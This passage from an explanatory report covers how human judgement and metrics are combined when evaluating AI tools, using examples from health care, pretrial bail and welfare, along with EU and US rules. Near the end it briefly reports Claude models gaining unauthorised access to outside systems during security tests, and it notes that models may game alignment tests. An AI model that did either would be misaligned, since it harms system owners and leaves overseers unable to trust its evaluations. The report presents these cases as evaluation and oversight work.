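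The audit's reference answers were clinicians' judgements. The researchers asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a given period, and if they said "no", the model was expected to identify that patient. This avoids waiting years for outcomes, but the clinicians can be wrong, as the physicians could be in the Greek triage study. The audit also found that both models missed more Hispanic or Latino men whose recorded race was "Other".

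Interviews cover questions that neither the simulation nor the audit can answer. According to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, the Stanford group that runs the ethics reviews interviews eight to ten people about each tool, including those proposing it, the staff who would use it, and patients. The group looks for conflicts in their values or expectations. For example, it asks patients what they want to be told about the tool and how they would balance the risk of false alarms against that of missed cases. A standing panel of patients trained in the basics of AI also joins focus groups and comments on the draft report. The ethics review should take no more than 30 days.

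With so few interviews, the group can discover that a concern exists but not how common it is. Its role is also slightly awkward, because it coaches the people proposing a tool to make the strongest case for it and then advises the hospital's decision-making committee on the same tool. The coaching may improve a plan, or it may teach applicants to make a weak plan sound stronger.

Of the first six tools that Callahan and colleagues assessed, two moved on to planning and implementation. HEAL-AI writes of its reviews, "Sometimes, we also help the organization say no." The count doesn't show how much the interviews contributed, because a tool can also stall over cost, limited usefulness or the hospital's computer systems. To find out, the hospital's committee could record a provisional decision before reading the ethics report and a final one afterwards. The group has published some of its reports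 as examples, listed in HEAL-AI's *Resources*, on tools for drafting radiology reports, summarising clinic visits and appealing against insurers' refusals to pay. Outsiders can examine the reasoning in these reports, but even a persuasive report isn't evidence that patients fared better.

### Pretrial risk scores in Dane County

Shortly after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides whether the person can go free on a promise to return, called a signature bond, or must first deposit cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a violent crime. It uses age and eight facts about criminal history, but not race or sex. A second formula combines these scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, and the commissioner can ignore the recommendation.

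From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county let researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab test the tool in a randomised trial, in which commissioners received the assessment in half of the hearings. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Commissioners' decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 24.5% when they had. In both groups, where the two differed, the tool's recommendation was usually stricter than the commissioner's decision.

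Judging these decisions is difficult because nobody can observe how a person who had to pay cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose a trial randomly splits 2,000 people into two equal groups, and commissioners use the tool for only one. They grant 750 signature bonds in each group. Of the people given these bonds, 150 miss court in the group without the tool and 140 in the group with it. Because the split was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would miss court on a signature bond. With the tool, commissioners must therefore have required cash bail from about ten more of them. Since the number of people required to pay cash bail was the same in both groups, commissioners must also have required it from about ten fewer people who would have turned up. They made about 20 fewer errors with the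 tool, although nobody knows the total number of errors in either group.

In the real trial, there was no such improvement, and commissioners made errors about equally often with and without the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the tool's recommendation had been final. They could only calculate a range, because some people whom the tool would have released had to pay cash bail. Even so, the tool alone would have made significantly more errors than the commissioners about missed court dates and violent crime, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model deciding alone also did worse, though any model available in 2024 is now far out of date.

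When a commissioner's decision matches the tool's recommendation, both make the same errors, so the whole difference comes from cases in which they disagreed. Overall, the commissioners' judgement was better in those cases. This is an exception to Meehl's general finding that formulas do at least as well as experts, but it may have more to do with policy than with prediction. The tool's recommendation depends on how much risk the county's formula allows, and a more lenient formula using the same scores might have matched the commissioners. The analysis also gives each kind of error equal weight, so someone who thinks a violent crime is far worse than an unnecessary demand for bail could still prefer the stricter tool.

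*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, which cover the whole trial and two years of follow-up. The tool changed some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the commissioner had the assessment, against 58% when the commissioner did not. But 28% of people in the group with the tool were involved in new criminal activity, against 27% in the group without it. The researchers also found no significant difference in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

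Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: the scores distinguished poorly between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to deter very few. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, commissioners could have prevented little misbehavior even with perfect predictions. Demanding cash from someone who then missed court anyway would count as a correct decision but would have achieved nothing.

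Before these results were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a memo that the county would provide the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020. The county heard the final results four years later, and the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the scores as something commissioners may use. The trial found no harm from the tool, so keeping it isn't reckless, but the county can no longer justify it by the improvements it had hoped for.

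### Did judgement change a decision, and was it right to?

In all four places, people's judgement could change what happened, but the evidence that they were right differs greatly.

| Place | Whose judgement mattered | Best evidence that it was right | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Workers who departed from wrong scores | Families with scores that were too low more often received services after a visit | What happened in homes that nobody visited |
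| Amsterdam | The official who ended the pilot | The model missed both of its targets | Whether another year of work would have made it fairer than caseworkers |
| Stanford | The committee that chooses which tools to adopt | The reasons given in its reviewers' reports | What the rejected tools would have done for patients |
| Dane County | Commissioners who departed from recommendations | Fewer errors than the tool would have made alone | How any one person given cash bail would otherwise have behaved |

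These unknowns all arise because people usually find out whether something they allowed goes wrong, but cannot find out whether something they stopped would have gone well. A cautious reviewer can therefore keep making needless refusals without seeing evidence that they were needless. Dane County avoided part of this problem by randomizing which of the commissioners' decisions the tool could influence. Allegheny County learned about its workers only because of a software fault and the county's unusual openness about it.

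The Participation Council, by contrast, doubted that the city should profile applicants at all, and a more accurate model would not have resolved that objection. The pilot partly confirmed its members' fear of discrimination, though the nationality bias it found was against Dutch applicants. Whether to profile applicants is a political question, and the city did not put it to a vote of its elected council before the pilot began.

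Instead of either stopping or continuing, Amsterdam could have run the model in shadow mode for another year, as Penda did with AI Consult, and compared its scores with the caseworkers' decisions. To learn what both had missed, investigators would also have had to check a random sample of applications that neither had flagged. The Participation Council would have had good reason to oppose this, because it would have meant examining people whom nobody suspected.

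## How are metrics, fairness tests and ratings combined into one decision?

Amsterdam's model missed both of the city's targets, so the city had a clear reason to end the pilot. The health ministry has more results to reconcile, and it needs a rule for combining them into one decision before it can release the referral adviser. It has accuracy against the doctors' answer key, the panel's ratings, error rates for remote and nearby patients, and many comments from nurses and parents.

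### A weighted total or separate minimums

Suppose an early version of the adviser has an accuracy of 0.94. The panel considers 90% of its outputs clear and complete (a quality score of 0.90) but only 60% safe to follow as written (a safety score of 0.60). As with the two-year-old, an output can match the answer key and still be unsafe. The ministry could give the three results weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and add them up:

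0.5 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.86

With a pass mark of 0.85, the adviser passes, although two in five of its outputs are unsafe. If the ministry instead requires a safety score of at least 0.95, regardless of its other results, the adviser fails.

The weights determine how much a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. Two extra points of accuracy make up for five lost points of safety, and an adviser with perfect accuracy and quality would pass with a safety score of 0.25. Different weights would not fully solve the problem, because a safety score of 0.85 would pass even if safety carried all the weight.

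Minimums can also lead to wrong decisions by chance. Suppose the ministry requires at least 95% of an adviser's outputs to be safe, and the panel rates 400 of them. An adviser whose true share of safe outputs is 96% will fail about one time in eight, and one whose true share is 94% will pass nearly a quarter of the time. The ministry could demand 95% confidence that the true share is above 95%, but an adviser could then have no more than 12 unsafe outputs among the 400, and about four in five advisers with a true share of 96% would fail. Each further minimum adds another chance of rejecting a good adviser, so the ministry should keep minimums for results that nothing else can make up for.

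It also needs a reason for choosing 0.95. The panel could rate doctors' referral plans on the same form, without knowing who wrote them. If these scored 0.93, a minimum of 0.95 would hold the adviser to a higher standard than the doctors meet.

Fairness results fit badly into a weighted total, because a small gap between groups earns points even when the advice is equally poor for both. A single overall minimum can hide a gap. If 80% of patients live near a clinic and 98% of their advice is safe, the adviser reaches 0.95 overall even if only 83% of the advice for remote patients is safe. Requiring 0.95 in each group avoids both problems, and the developer can't pass by making the advice for nearby patients worse. The panel would need more time to rate enough outputs from each group.

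A weighted total is still useful for ranking the products that meet every minimum. All of them are acceptable, so the ministry can reasonably trade a little clarity for a little accuracy.

### Why the rule should come before the results

Suppose a second supplier offers an adviser that is less accurate but much safer.

| | Accuracy | Quality | Safety | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
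|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.860 | 0.826 |
| Second adviser | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.859 | 0.871 |

Both sets of weights sound reasonable. An official who has already seen the scores can pick the winner by picking the weights, perhaps without realising it. They could also move the pass mark, choose which groups to compare or exclude awkward cases as "unclear". The ministry should write down and date all of these choices before anyone sees a result. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act will require part of this, because providers of high-risk systems will have to test them against metrics and thresholds that they have defined in advance.

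Human readers are useful partly because they notice dangers that nobody wrote down, and a completely rigid rule would waste this benefit. The ministry could let the panel stop a release over a serious danger missing from the criteria, but count a newly discovered merit only in the next test, on new cases. This makes the ministry slower to release a useful tool, which is a drawback because nurses without the tool make mistakes too.

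### When results conflict

If the answer key and the panel disagree, the ministry should first read the outputs concerned. Suppose it reads 100 outputs that match the key but that the panel rated unsafe. In 70 of them, the adviser was right to refer the patient but named a hospital the family can't reach. The two results don't contradict each other, so the ministry should apply the safety minimum. In another 20, the answer key is wrong, so the ministry should correct it and recalculate every adviser's accuracy. In the last ten, the raters wrongly assumed that the clinic had no oxygen. They should rate these outputs again, along with any they accepted because of the same assumption. Correcting only the mistakes that counted against the adviser would inflate its score.

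Whoever is responsible for the decision has to settle conflicts about values, preferably before the test, because rereading can't resolve them. These conflicts include which errors matter more when two fairness metrics clash, and how much risk is acceptable.

### Spending scarce expert time

Suppose the adviser produces 10,000 outputs in a month and an AI judge flags 500 of them as doubtful. Of the flagged outputs, 20% are seriously wrong, and 0.5% of the other 9,500 are too. The experts have time to read 500 outputs.

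| What the experts read | Serious errors found | What they learn about the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 flagged outputs | 100 | Little, because they read none of the other 9,500 |
| 500 outputs chosen at random | About 7 | A rough estimate |
| 100 flagged and 400 unflagged outputs, each chosen at random | About 22 | An estimate about as precise as 950 random readings would give |

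Reading the flagged outputs is the best way to find errors while somebody can still call the patient back, but it can't measure how often the adviser is wrong. The true error rate is about 1.5%. The 20% is far too high as an overall rate, and 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, or 1%, is too low because it leaves out the about 47 errors that the AI judge missed.

Only a random sample of the unflagged outputs can show how much the AI judge misses, and a small sample gives too imprecise an estimate. Among 100 unflagged outputs, the experts would probably find no serious errors (a 61% chance), but that result would be compatible with nearly 300 missed errors in the month. Among 400, they would find two on average, which would be compatible with anything from about 6 to 170 missed errors in the month. If neither the adviser nor the AI judge changed, a year of monthly samples of 400 would provide 4,800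 outputs and about 24 errors, enough for a usable estimate. The errors found would also show which kinds of mistake the AI judge misses.

Random samples don't help with extremely rare events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of the models' activity and identified three incidents. The scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts in which the models had internet access. Staff discovered these while collecting material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them.

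Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. People reading a random sample would almost certainly have missed four cases among 481 million. A second search that worked differently from the first was a better check, although it would still have missed any incident that left none of the signs it looked for. The first search had failed to choose the right material to examine, and reviewers can easily forget to check that step.

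### From comments to new tests

Suppose nurses and panel members have written 300 comments on the adviser's outputs. Two people independently give each comment a short label, or code, such as "destination closed" or "too long to read". They compare their codes, settle the differences and group similar codes into themes. Each comment keeps its case number, so anyone who doubts a theme can read the outputs that the comments refer to.

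A theme shows what people complained about but often not what went wrong. To find out, the ministry can trace a problem from the output to the decision. Learning for Sustainability's *How do we know whether AI is improving the work?*, a practitioner's blog post, illustrates this with a composite example. An AI summary of a public consultation is broadly accurate but reduces one disagreement to a brief qualification. The disagreement never reaches the next meeting's agenda or the decision record. Someone who checked only the summary might reasonably have approved it. An evaluator can see where the disagreement was lost by comparing the original notes, the summary, people's edits, the agenda and the decision record. The AI may not be responsible, since a human reviewer could have left the disagreement out of the agenda.

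Suppose nine comments about the adviser have the code "destination closed". Using the case numbers, the ministry traces seven of them to one hospital, which stopped admitting children at night in March. The adviser's list of hospitals dates from January, so the developer needs to update the list but can leave the model's medical reasoning alone. The ministry adds the yes/no criterion "The named facility admits children at the expected time of arrival" to its form and applies it to all the stored night-time cases. This gives an error rate, which the nine comments could not. The ministry should then test the developer's fix on new cases, because the developer may have fixed only the cases it was shown.

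In the South African study of an AI jury, Rouillard and colleagues read the cases in which the jury had rated a diagnosis as much safer than the specialists had. In one, the specialists were worried about the possible diagnoses listed at admission, whereas the jury had concentrated on the final diagnosis, which was correct. The researchers concluded that the jury's instructions should specify how much weight each part of the answer deserves, a change they would not have identified from the average scores.

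The number of comments under a theme is a poor guide to how important the theme is. Learning for Sustainability points out that a view held by few people may identify a serious risk or come from those who will bear the consequences. One mother's remark that the road floods in the rainy season could matter more than forty complaints about long answers. The ministry's decision record should therefore list each serious comment, however rare, and say what was done about it. Some comments can't be turned into tests. If a parent objects to any use of software in a child's care, a better score doesn't address the objection, so the minister has to answer it.

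### When judgement excuses a bad score

An institution can also use judgement to excuse results it doesn't like. An official who wants to release the adviser can usually find a reason to dismiss a low safety score, such as that the raters were harsh, the cases were unusual or the next version will be better. Some of these reasons will be true, which makes the bad ones harder to spot. A crude metric that the ministry always applies may protect patients better than a safety minimum it waives whenever it is inconvenient.

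The public may not distinguish thorough human review from minimal review. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a person. This gap disappeared overall when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal, though among Black liberals it only narrowed. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process seem legitimate.

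Meehl's broken-leg exception suggests that the reason for overriding a score should be a fact that the score left out and that others can check. The ministry should require the reason in writing before release, along with the evidence for it and what would show it to be wrong. A named person who neither built nor bought the adviser should make the decision. The ministry should also log every override, whether it releases a system that failed or rejects one that passed. If all ten overrides in the log favoured release, an auditor should ask why the ministry only ever judged failing scores to be mistaken. The ministry could also compare the performance of systems released by override with that of the other systems it released. These safeguards can't prevent a bad excuse, but they make it easier to discover later, provided that someone outside the ministry reads the log.

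Sometimes no score can settle the question, and experts have to judge an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The argument is a chain of claims, many qualified with words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed it for METR in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it, which gave readers more information than a pass or a fail would have. Because their agreement rests mainly on the models' limited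 abilities, it may not hold for more capable models. The review was not fully independent, because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and the company could veto publication, although Anthropic made no redactions.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the risk that a powerful AI system will resist human control, and a model may do well on an alignment test because training taught it to game such tests. If evaluators publish their reasons as well as their verdict, other experts can at least find the weak step in the argument.

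### What official rules require

As of December 2026, the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 27 will apply from December 2027 because it covers only the sensitive uses. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

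Article 14 is mainly about system design. The European Commission's text requires that the people overseeing a system be able to override its outputs, detect unexpected performance and stop it safely. It also requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must provide overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for automation bias as asymmetric. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling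 awareness of the bias, but a clinic that uses the system decides its nurses' workload, which may matter more.

The European Commission's *Article 27* requires public bodies, private providers of public services and certain lenders and insurers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected, the risks to them, the oversight measures and the complaint arrangements. The article does not require consultation with those groups, so a city could comply without holding one like Amsterdam's.

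Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where an institution relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An institution therefore can't be sure of avoiding Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the software recommends.

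The main US federal rules are in M-25-21, a memorandum issued in April 2025 by OMB, the White House's budget office. It binds federal agencies, but not private hospitals or county courts. The memorandum defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, as quoted in Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, complete an impact assessment and monitor the systems continuously (ML Strategies, 2025). They must also provide human oversight and, where appropriate, seek feedback from users and the public. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, they must report any waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly, which amounts to an official log of overrides.

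Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* found that some, including NASA and the Labor Department, had met the deadline, a few appeared to have missed it entirely, and others had reclassified some of their uses. Reclassifying a use may be correct, but it also lets an agency avoid the requirements without a public waiver.

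The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework allows both quantitative and qualitative methods, and recommends that organisations document the risks they cannot measure.

| Rule | Testing | Human oversight | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers must test; deployers must monitor | Providers must make it possible; deployers must assign people | Employers must inform workers, but Articles 14, 26 and 27 don't require consultation |
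| GDPR Article 22 | Not covered | A right to human intervention in some automated decisions | The person affected can express a view and contest the decision |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Required before and during use | Required | Feedback from users and the public where appropriate |
| NIST framework | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

Meeting one of these duties doesn't meet the others. A ministry could test the adviser thoroughly and still give nurses no authority to reject its advice, or it could give them that authority without knowing how often they use it well. The AI Act requires the provider to look for bias. The European Union's 2026 amendments allow deployers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias when no other data would do, but explicitly don't require them to check. None of these rules specifies how to weigh a good accuracy score against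 a poor safety rating, so each institution has to write that rule itself.
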